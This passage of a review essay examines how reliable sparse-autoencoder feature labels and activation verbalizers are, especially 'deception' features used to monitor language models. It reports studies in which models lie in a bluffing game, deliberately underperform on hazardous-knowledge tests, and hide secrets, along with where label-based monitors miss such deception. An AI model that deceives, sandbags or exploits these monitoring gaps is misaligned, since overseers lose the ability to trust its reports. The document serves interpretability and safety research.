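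The argument gets weaker when conditions change. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which a method would work on that task but fail at the real goal. The feature might work because it responds to long disputes with suppliers, which happen to produce many false reports. It would then be useless for a model that summarises medical records, and nobody could tell that from the 60 hits. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers built on SAE features fail when the data change. Knowing what a feature responds to helps to predict where the flag will stop working.

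Also, reviewers can count only the hits they recognise. If a deception fools them, they record the transcript as honest. The flag's record is therefore weakest for the cases that matter most in a safety assessment. And a developer who writes that "deception features were inactive" has abandoned the pragmatic position, because the sentence relies entirely on the meaning of the word "deception" to reassure readers.

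The pragmatists have a fair complaint about demanding counterfactual evidence for every use. Joshi and colleagues admit that such evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, and requiring it would exclude nearly all of interpretability. Recent work at Anthropic suggests a way to test tools without first agreeing on what their outputs mean. An automated system called CHIVE finds unexpected behaviour in transcripts, edits the prompts and records whether the behaviour changes. It also writes an explanation of each case, which the researchers don't treat as ground truth, however convincing it sounds. They judge an interpretability tool by whether it helps another AI agent predict the recorded outcomes. If a feature label passed such a test, there would be some reason to trust it for predicting how a model reacts to changes in its prompt. The test would not show that the feature caused anything,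 because CHIVE edits the prompt, not the feature.

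## How often automatic labels are wrong

Estimates of how often automatic labels fail range from 4% to about 55%, largely because researchers count different things as failures. A label can be false, too broad, too narrow or hard to read, or it can describe a feature's inputs when the feature's effect on the output matters more. Anyone citing a label as evidence needs to know which of these faults a study counted.

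### Nineteen failures in fifty labels

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked automatic labels for the first 50 features in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B. The labels came from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. To pass, a label had to account for most of the feature's activity, fit in a sentence or two, hold in edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one criterion.

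| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens that left out the feature's response to paragraph breaks |
| About inputs, though the feature concerned outputs | 7 | An input pattern, for a feature that anticipates words to do with applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
| Hard to read | 3 | 89 words, where 14 were enough |

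Only two labels, or 4%, were factually wrong, so the 38% failure rate is much higher than the rate of false labels. Three more labels were technically correct but unreadable. The other 14 failed labels gave a wrong idea of the feature's scope or left out what it does. The sample is small, so all these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 52% for any failure and about 1% to 13% for factual errors.

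A label that is too broad can do more damage in a safety assessment than a false one, because the error is harder to notice. If a feature responds only to sarcasm, a reader who opens its dashboard will soon see that the label "short substrings" is wrong, but "deception" would seem to fit, because sarcastic people say things they don't mean. A system card that cited the "deception" label would suggest something much worse than sarcasm.

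The seven labels about inputs reveal a gap in Delphi, which doesn't look at the words a feature promotes and so describes whatever the preceding texts have in common. Some features, like the "say 8" feature, are easier to describe by the words they promote, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues described in earlier work. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of features are of this kind. Lin's newer method does show the explainer the tokens that follow, so their claim that all current automated methods get these features wrong is too strong. But many stored labels come from older methods, and readers can't tell from a label's wording that it has this problem.

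### How a score can favour the cruder label

Parkhamchuk and Payne also compared three sets of labels for 27 features. Interpretability researchers wrote one set, using Neuronpedia to try out test sentences and steering. An AI agent with similar tools wrote another, and Delphi generated the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge for detection and fuzzing. The embedding score compares numerical representations of the label and the texts, so it needs no judge.

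| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' label scored best on only one of the 27 features. On one of the others, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert had found that the feature is also active on "thus far" and "to date", and had specified which word in each phrase activates it, but that label scored 59%.

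Suppose the test used 100 active and 100 inactive texts, and 95 of the active ones contained "so far", while five contained one of the other phrases. With Delphi's label, the scorer accepts the 95, misses the five and rejects all the inactive texts:

(0.95 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.975

The label pays only 2.5 points for leaving out two of the three phrases. A scorer that applied the expert's label perfectly would get 1. To end up at 0.59, it has to get many easy texts wrong, for instance by accepting only 18 of the 100 active ones:

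(0.18 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.59

Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the qualifications in the experts' labels make the scorer less accurate. The embedding scores fit this explanation, since the experts' labels trail by less than two points when no language model has to apply the label as a rule. A stronger scorer than Haiku 4.5 might also handle long labels better.

It is less certain that the experts' labels were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne say they were, but mainly by the five criteria the experts had set out to meet. One expert label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored only 30.5% on detection, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it held up in manual tests, but a score that low could also mean the label was wrong.

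The agent's behaviour is another reason to be cautious about scores. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then made 45 attempts to reword the label for a gain of 2%, without investigating further. It seldom used steering, which could have revealed the output-centred features, because the results didn't raise its score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. A developer who picks labels by score will therefore tend to get phrases that are easy to apply but may leave out part of what the feature does.

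### Weak activations and silent features

The top texts on a feature's dashboard often look tidy because they come from a small, unusual part of the feature's activity. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total, and they look different and much noisier.

A feature might be active on 10,000 tokens and have a label that fits all of the 200 strongest activations but only half of the other 9,800. The label would be correct for 5,100 of the 10,000 tokens, or 51%, but a reader who checked it against only the 200 strongest activations would find no mistakes.

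Weak activations add little to the reconstruction, and a researcher can exclude most of the noise by counting only strong activations. But readers can't tell from the sentence "the deception feature was active" whether the activation was strong enough for the label to be reliable.

A feature can also fail to activate on texts that fit its label. Researchers call a feature sensitive if it reliably activates on such texts. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, Tian and colleagues formally defined sensitivity and found that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Checking a label against only the texts that activate the feature can't reveal this problem, because the missed cases are texts where the feature is inactive.

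Kim and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's label fitted its own texts, and the researcher noticed the gap only by comparing the two features. If a "deception" feature had a similar gap, for example for false reports about prices, its inactivity during a price negotiation would not be evidence that the model was honest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), likewise warns against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

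### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

A good label score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of these models with random parameters, which predict text very poorly. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

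For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In small models, such as the one with 70 million parameters, the trained version scored clearly higher. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that even repeated words had different inputs each time, and scores fell to about chance.

The control suggests why random models do so well. Even a random model receives the same numbers each time the word "bridge" occurs, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to "bridge", and an explainer can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open, but their measure of how specific the features are fits this account. It is the entropy of a feature's activity across different tokens:

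H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Features from the random models usually had lower entropy than those from the trained models. Entropy also rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features, but not in the random models.

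These results mean that a high average score is poor evidence that a dictionary has recovered the concepts a model uses. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting scores for a random version of the model alongside those for the trained one. The labels may still be accurate, since "the word 'bridge'" can correctly describe a feature of a random model, and the features of trained models may still be meaningful.

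The difference matters most for abstract labels. A random model is unlikely to have a feature for deception, but it could easily have one for the word "lie". An explainer given twenty sentences containing "lie" might well label the feature "deception", and that label would score well on randomly chosen texts.

### Counterexamples and colliding descriptions

A label can also fit many features equally well. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention a test for this by McCann, called descriptive collision, which checks whether one description also fits unrelated features. If the label "legal language" scores 0.85 on the feature it was written for, but also 0.80 on each of three features for contracts, court names and Latin phrases, a reader can't tell from the label which of the four was active. Ordinary scoring misses this because its random inactive texts seldom activate any of the four.

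The obvious remedy is to test labels against harder counterexamples. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that don't activate a feature but closely resemble those that do, like the one about the ladle in the earlier kitchen example. They report that such sentences are better at showing that labels are false, and that they expose biases in existing labelling methods.

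Their method also revises each label repeatedly, exploring alternatives in a tree, and builds it from separate components. Components help when a feature responds to more than one thing, because a single phrase would be either vague or incomplete. Both changes improved the labels in their tests. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had some success with the same approach. It correctly identified one feature as responding to nouns related to television, which Delphi had attributed to the preposition "on". But the agent's average scores stayed slightly below Delphi's, so the benefit of revising labels is easy to miss unless the scoring also includes hard counterexamples.

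### When no label would fit

Sometimes a label is wrong because of a problem with the feature itself. In Kim and colleagues' November 2026 study, three researchers each sorted all 16,384 Gemma features by whether their labels fitted and, if not, why. Each feature had labels from three language models. The researchers judged a small number of features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

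| Verdict | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the texts | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Labels missed a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels missed a shared context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three researchers found about half of the features well explained (45% to 51%). Of the rest, 84% to 89% had no coherent pattern for a label to describe. A better explainer wouldn't help with those features, and a confident label for one of them will mislead.

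The exact numbers are not very reliable. Kim and colleagues gave a final verdict by hand on only 88, 85 and 106 features. They compared these verdicts and the classifier's with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had sorted with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The verdicts given by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the categories and equals 1 if every verdict is right. The classifier scored only 0.23 to 0.29. It probably did better on the dictionary as a whole, because the reference set contains unusually many difficult features, but nobody measured how much better. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that output-centred features may need a category of their own, so some of the 7,000 or so features with "no coherent pattern" may have a pattern in the words they promote.

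Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison also gives some support to the finding that the features themselves are often the problem. The best label for each feature, whoever wrote it, scored an average of 91.6% for the five features most concentrated on a single token and 76.7% for the five most diffuse. They take this as weak evidence that feature quality limits label quality.

Filtering by score doesn't reliably remove incoherent features. Kim and colleagues tried a rule that used only scores and other automatic measures, and it accepted 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set as well explained. The human researchers did much better, recognising between 67% and 87% of the incoherent features, but they also rejected many features that the reference set counted as well explained.

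These results are fairly encouraging for browsing. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, 31 of the 50 labels met every criterion, and Kim and colleagues' three researchers accepted roughly half of a whole dictionary. When a feature was clear, the researchers could judge it confidently from the agreement among its three automatic labels. In an earlier comparison by Paulo and colleagues, label scores also agreed fairly well with human ratings. But readers can't tell from these results whether a particular label in a system card is accurate.

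### False statements by activation verbalizers

Activation verbalizers make many more separate claims than feature labels do, and the source text doesn't support most of them. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models. A DeepSeek model split each description into single claims and checked them against the source text. It classified 76% to 93% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted, depending on the verbalizer. "Unsupported" includes claims that the text doesn't confirm, so these figures don't measure how many claims are false. They also exclude predictions about upcoming text and claims about the hidden computation of the model being described.

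One source text gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's description correctly says that the sentence is about someone's real name, but all three names it includes are wrong: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two end a little like "Grizzell".

Descriptions like this can still be a good guide to a text's general content, even when most of their individual claims lack support. A language model that saw only the description picked the source text's true continuation from ten candidates in 97% to 99% of cases. It also correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the source such as topic, tense and sentiment.

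Training doesn't seem to reduce the rate of false or unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers made false claims "at a substantial rate" and that the rate stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, which may explain why their results differ.

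A more extreme experiment suggests why. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a verbalizer whose training researchers deliberately began with implausible descriptions. By the end of training, activations could be reconstructed from its texts almost as well as from an ordinary verbalizer's (68% of the variance explained, against 70%), but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6%. Nobody had checked the model's judgments against human opinion, so the plausibility figures are uncertain.

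Newer training methods reduce unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues changed the reward to reflect the whole range of activations a description could fit, instead of only their average. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from between 78% and 84% to between 61% and 73%, while the descriptions stayed about as useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which avoids errors without telling readers more.

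That final phase can correct only claims that somebody can check. The judge is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the author's intent or the model's inner state. A verbalizer trained this way may become more accurate about the text without becoming any more accurate about what the model believes or plans. Readers who notice that its claims about the text have improved could easily place more trust in its claims about the model.

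### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Philosophers Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the descriptions have a more basic problem than made-up details. They point out that a description passes the reconstruction test if it contains enough information to recover the activation. It can therefore identify the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does.

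Their example is a description with two parts. The first is that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second is that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part alone may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed activation.

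An intervention can distinguish between these cases. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found a feature that seemed to represent Texas, suppressed it and put a feature for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had played some other role, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

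Supporters of verbalizers can reply that descriptions pass similar tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of a rhyme the model was planning and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with other words to match. They turned the difference between the two descriptions into a steering direction, and the model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test they changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and the model became more likely to follow its instructions. Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show the words correspond to something that influences the output. They deny that the edits show what it is, since a belief about rewards and a plain representation of the instructions would both respond to the same steering.

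This argument shows that a good reconstruction can't prove that an explanation is correct. It doesn't show that explanations are usually wrong, and experiments on that question have had mixed results so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong general agreement between verbalizer descriptions and SAE features, though the descriptions were often too specific to compare exactly. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess facts such as the native language of an essay's author. It did better with the verbalizer's descriptions than with the essay for nearly every wording of the question. The descriptions evidently brought out information that the model had but couldn't readily use.

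Claims about why a model acted have fared worse. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor their improved method made much difference. They also report that in the CHIVE tests, which use edited prompts, verbalizers and several other tools that read activations gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

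## Whether features labelled "deception" track deceptive behaviour

A risk assessment is more likely to cite a feature labelled "deception" than one labelled "legal language", so error rates for labels in general don't settle how far to trust deception labels. To test such a label, researchers need a situation where they know a model is lying. They can then check whether the feature is active during the lie, and whether changing the feature stops the lie. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues ran both checks in *The Secret Agenda* (September 2025), using a game that rewards lying.

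### The Secret Agenda game

The game is adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game in which each player secretly belongs to one of two teams, the Liberals or the Fascists. The model receives an invented record of the earlier rounds and joins in round six as a candidate for president. It is the secret leader of the Fascists, who win at once if the other players elect it. Two players demand to know which team it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but they also state that nobody enforces this and that the new president can pardon offenders. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

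All 38 models that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lied at least once, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. All six models that played a version of the game with Snails and Slugs also lied at least once, so the political theme doesn't explain the lying. Some models were sometimes honest, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted that it was playing for a team called the Liars.

"At least once" is a low bar, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. DeLeeuw and colleagues also lost many records when a hosting service closed. An appendix lists Grok 3 as having the lowest rate of lying, 2 out of 10, but according to a figure caption only two of ten Grok trials survived, so it isn't clear what that rate means. The prompt opens by ordering the model to play ruthlessly and adds "your only concern is winning". DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out any conclusion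 about how often models lie unprompted.

A prompted lie is still useful for testing labels, because the prompt gives the model its role and the model then writes something false about that role. Bluffing in a game may count as role-play, in which case a feature for real deception should stay inactive, but a reader couldn't infer that from a label like "deception and manipulation".

### Four quiet features and one active one

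The results from the 38 models establish only the deceptive behaviour. To study the features, DeLeeuw and colleagues used public dictionaries for the Gemma and Llama model families. They searched the automatic labels in the Gemma dictionary for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood", then checked the matching features against transcripts containing clear lies.

| Feature | Automatic label | Activity during the lies |
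|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | inactive in most examples |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | inactive in most examples |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | inactive in most examples |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | inactive in most examples |
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | reliably active |

The second row is the most surprising, since a candidate lying in an election speech fits the label very closely. The same four features were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its insider trading from its manager. That test is somewhat different because Gemma was processing another model's lie.

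The secrecy feature is not much of a success either, because every player in this game has a secret role and the feature might be just as active when an honest player speaks. DeLeeuw and colleagues report neither a comparison with honest speeches nor the share of lies in which each feature was active. They write in an appendix that features 14971, 1741 and 5665 were "consistently flagged". This probably refers to the keyword search, but if it refers to activity, it contradicts the main text.

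The features may have been inactive because their labels are wrong. The labels may also be right only about a topic, so that the features respond to stories about betrayal but not to a false statement that never mentions betrayal. Or the features may respond to some kinds of deception and miss others. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show that Gemma has no feature for strategic lying, since no search by label can show that.

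### Steering more than 100 features

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop the lying. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B, using a steering dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire. On the dashboard, −1 suppresses a feature completely and +1 amplifies it to the maximum. The abstract describes all of these features as related to deception, but the appendix shows that some were about identity or reporting.

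Fully suppressing a deception-labelled feature never produced an honest answer. The model played the leader of the Slugs and kept telling the others "I am a Snail". It lied with the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1. With "Deceptive or manipulative tricks", it lied openly at −1 and became incoherent at +1. The wording of the lie sometimes changed, which suggests that a few of the features affect how the model lies but not whether it lies.

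Topical features were much easier to control. By adjusting "Bananas and banana-related concepts", the team could keep the model from mentioning bananas. This shows that the dashboard worked, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because talking about bananas requires words about bananas, whereas "I am a Snail" contains no words about deception. A feature that represents deception as a topic might have nothing to suppress in that sentence. A closer comparison, which DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report, would be to suppress "tactical deception" and see whether the model stops *discussing* deception. If it did, the label would describe the topic correctly but still not help prevent lies.

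The appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the model's answers became much less coherent.
- Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that it otherwise answered honestly.

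Only the last of these fits its label, which describes victims of deception rather than deceivers. In the second, a feature labelled as being about grammar affected honesty more than any single feature labelled "deception" did.

The first exception is hard to interpret. If several features carry out the same function, suppressing one leaves the others active, and tests on single features would miss a real effect. But suppressing several at once can also break the model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three features in a small Qwen model that they could suppress one at a time without harming unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three together, the model filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the activations by the same amount in random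 directions. An honest answer from a model in that state would be weak evidence that the features control lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the features may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them stops the lie only because the model can no longer play properly.

Another limit is the narrow range of steering strengths, since a test at one or two strengths can miss what a feature does at others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, the Qwen model made such statements in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Turning the feature up should have produced more of them, but at a middle setting the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest setting the disclaimers disappeared. Many of the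 answers at the middle setting were not fully coherent, though a Gemma model showed a cleaner switch of the same kind.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that the texts activating a feature don't always predict how the feature affects the model's behaviour. It covers 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, tested at steering strengths that left the model's general abilities largely intact. Turning up a feature for "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10% but its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

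DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features chosen by searching labels didn't detect or prevent one kind of prompted lie in two model families. This is narrower than their subtitle, which calls current safety tools "blind", and in the paper they call the findings preliminary. The steering has also become difficult to repeat exactly, because Goodfire has retired its demo interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

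### Activations without labels

The final experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored labels when selecting features. They wrote 149 prompts inviting a Llama model to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses into three groups: those that made the trade, those that found a trade but didn't make it, and refusals, which were the majority. For each feature they then calculated

difference = |mean activity when the model traded − mean activity when it refused|

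and ranked the features by the result. They also drew maps on which responses with similar feature activity appear close together. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters, both for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for the 70-billion-parameter one.

DeLeeuw and colleagues looked up the labels of the top features in the smaller model and found "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". None of these labels mentions deception. The features may have separated the responses by subject matter, since a response that makes a trade contains quantities and orders, while a refusal is more likely to mention the law. Anyone could make that distinction by reading the responses. Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it. The experiment shows that a group of features can separate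 two kinds of response without help from labels, but it doesn't show that the features detect deception.

There is better evidence that activations contain information about lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on known falsehoods. The detectors caught 94% of one model's false denials of a hidden goal and wrongly flagged 3% of another model's honest denials. SAE features don't seem to make this information easier to use. On most datasets in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors using SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 27B did about as well as detectors using raw activations, or slightly worse. Both kinds of detector learn from examples of lies and honest statements, so neither depends on correct feature labels.

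### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also deceive its developer by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters for risk decisions because a model that hides dangerous knowledge looks safer than it is. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports partial success in undoing sandbagging by steering, which seems to conflict with the results from the Secret Agenda game.

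They used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and features from Goodfire. The model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and got 58.6% right. When the prompt warned that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, it got 15.6% right. The researchers then steered it with 15 features, each at four strengths. Five had labels related to sandbagging, deception or testing, five were about expertise and accuracy, and five were unrelated controls. They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

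recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

The best features recovered about a quarter of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues write that evaluation-related features did better than the controls, though they call the results ambiguous. The individual figures are in the project's forum post, *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, which describes the same experiment and so isn't an independent replication. The last column below converts each recovery figure back into accuracy.

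| Change to the model or prompt | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Random selection probability word problems" turned down (control) | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" turned down | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions" turned up (control) | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| A note in the prompt saying that this is not an evaluation | 83.3% | 51.4% |

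A control feature gave the best result. The feature whose label is almost a definition of sandbagging came second, closely followed by another control, about Japanese emoticons. An auditor who had tested only the sandbagging feature would have seen accuracy rise by more than ten points and might well have concluded that its label was right.

The steering results may only reflect guessing. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. The sandbagging model got only 15.6%, presumably because it recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. Anything that made it guess instead would raise its accuracy to about 25%, a "recovery" of 22%, without revealing any hidden knowledge. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is nearly three points, so none of the three steering results in the table is clearly better than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues also worry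 that steering may only have added "more targeted noise", but they didn't steer in random directions for comparison, which would have helped to test this. The note in the prompt did recover real knowledge, since guessing can't explain 51.4% accuracy, but the researchers don't expect such a simple trick to work on a model that is good at sandbagging.

Suspicious labels can also appear when nothing is wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, examined two versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the researchers knew were sandbagging, because colleagues had trained them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The most active features during tests included some about programming errors, hedging and refusal. The researchers treat these features as weak evidence that a model is making mistakes on purpose. One feature,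 "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active during tests than in ordinary chat, but its activity was only weakly related to how much the models sandbagged.

Taylor and colleagues also looked at the original Llama model, which had not been trained to sandbag. Its most active feature on the tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although none of its answers contained an explicit refusal. They acknowledge that an auditor could have taken this as a sign of sandbagging. They did this analysis after the audit, when they knew which models were sandbagging, and still couldn't agree on how useful the features would have been.

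### Choosing features by their effects

Steering might work better if researchers choose features by starting from the model's behaviour, as Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) did in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what one part of a layer does to its input, so researchers can trace how features in one layer influence features in later layers. Qwen3-4B received a secret word and an instruction to keep it hidden, and then a user asked for the word. The researchers traced connections from words such as "hidden" to the model's answer, noted features linked to secrecy or negation, and kept those that could reverse the answer when steered.

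This produced 112 features. Turning down the ten most common made the model reveal the word in every case where it had hidden the word before. Turning down two of them, "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", had the same effect, whereas other pairs from the ten worked 45.8% of the time on average. These results are much stronger evidence than a label search could give, because every feature on the list had already changed the model's behaviour at least once.

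This is evidence about keeping secrets, however, because Lim and colleagues counted any answer that withheld the word as deceptive, even though the model was following instructions and need not have said anything false. Turning the features *up* was less successful. The model switched to hiding the word in only 21% of the cases where it had been revealing it, and switched to revealing it in half of the cases where it had been hiding it. If these features simply controlled concealment, turning them up should not have made the model reveal secrets.

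### Searching, proving and reassuring

Even a feature that responds to deception can be useful for one purpose and nearly useless for another. In a hypothetical example, a company has 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which are deceptive. A feature labelled "deception" is active on 60% of the deceptive transcripts and 2% of the honest ones.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 60 | 1,998 | 2,058 |
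| Feature inactive | 40 | 97,902 | 97,942 |

The chance that a transcript is deceptive, given what the feature does, is

P(deceptive | active) = 60 / 2,058 ≈ 2.9%

P(deceptive | inactive) = 40 / 97,942 ≈ 0.04%

This feature is excellent as a search aid. Staff who read the 2,058 transcripts it flags will find 60 deceptive ones, or about one in 34. They would have to read about 60,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find as many. The false alarms only take extra time to read.

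About 97% of the transcripts the feature flags are honest, so an active deception feature is far from proof that the model deceived anyone. The problem gets worse if an auditor checks many features and reports whichever one is active. If 20 features were each active on an independent random 2% of honest transcripts, about a third of honest transcripts would activate at least one.

The feature is even weaker as evidence that a transcript is honest. A developer could truthfully report that a transcript has a 99.96% chance of being honest if the feature was inactive on it, but that chance was already 99.9% before anyone measured the feature. The figure is high almost entirely because deception is rare, and in practice the developer may not know how rare it is. The feature also missed 40 of the 100 deceptive transcripts.

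An alarm and a reassurance depend on different error rates. Keeping deception at 1 in 1,000 and changing how the feature behaves gives:

| Active on deceptive transcripts | Active on honest transcripts | Chance of deception if active | Chance of deception if inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 2.9% | 0.041% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.040% |
| 95% | 2% | 4.5% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.092% |

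Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.1% makes an alarm about thirteen times as informative but hardly changes what can be inferred when the feature is inactive. Inactivity is reassuring only if the feature misses very few deceptive transcripts, as in the third row. Misses are also harder to measure than false alarms, as Templeton and colleagues found. To measure them, the company would need transcripts that it already knows are deceptive and that resemble the deception it is worried about.

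False alarms are also easier to discover than missed deception, because someone reads the flagged transcript and may find it harmless. Nobody has a reason to read the 97,942 unflagged transcripts, so the 40 deceptive ones among them can go unnoticed indefinitely.

Deception labels have been tested on only a few collections of known lies. One is the Secret Agenda transcripts, and four of the five features in the Gemma test were inactive on most of them. If a feature were active on only 10% of deceptive transcripts, as in the last row, its inactivity would hardly be worth reporting, because it would lower the chance of deception only from 0.1% to 0.092%.

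## Feature labels in the Claude Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, is a safety assessment published in April 2026. It uses features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" to interpret episodes in which the model broke rules or worked around them. The card contains both detailed findings and short summaries of them, so readers can check whether the summaries claim more than the findings support.

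### The monitoring pipeline

Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer of the model, about two thirds of the way through it. It then used the features to monitor post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Anthropic describes these steps:

1. Researchers list concepts to look for, including deception, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated system builds pairs of contrasting texts for each concept, and the researchers use the pairs to find matching features.
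2. The pipeline samples training transcripts and records each feature's highest activity in each one. It flags a transcript if that value falls in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
3. Claude sorts the flagged transcripts into clusters and discards those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it.
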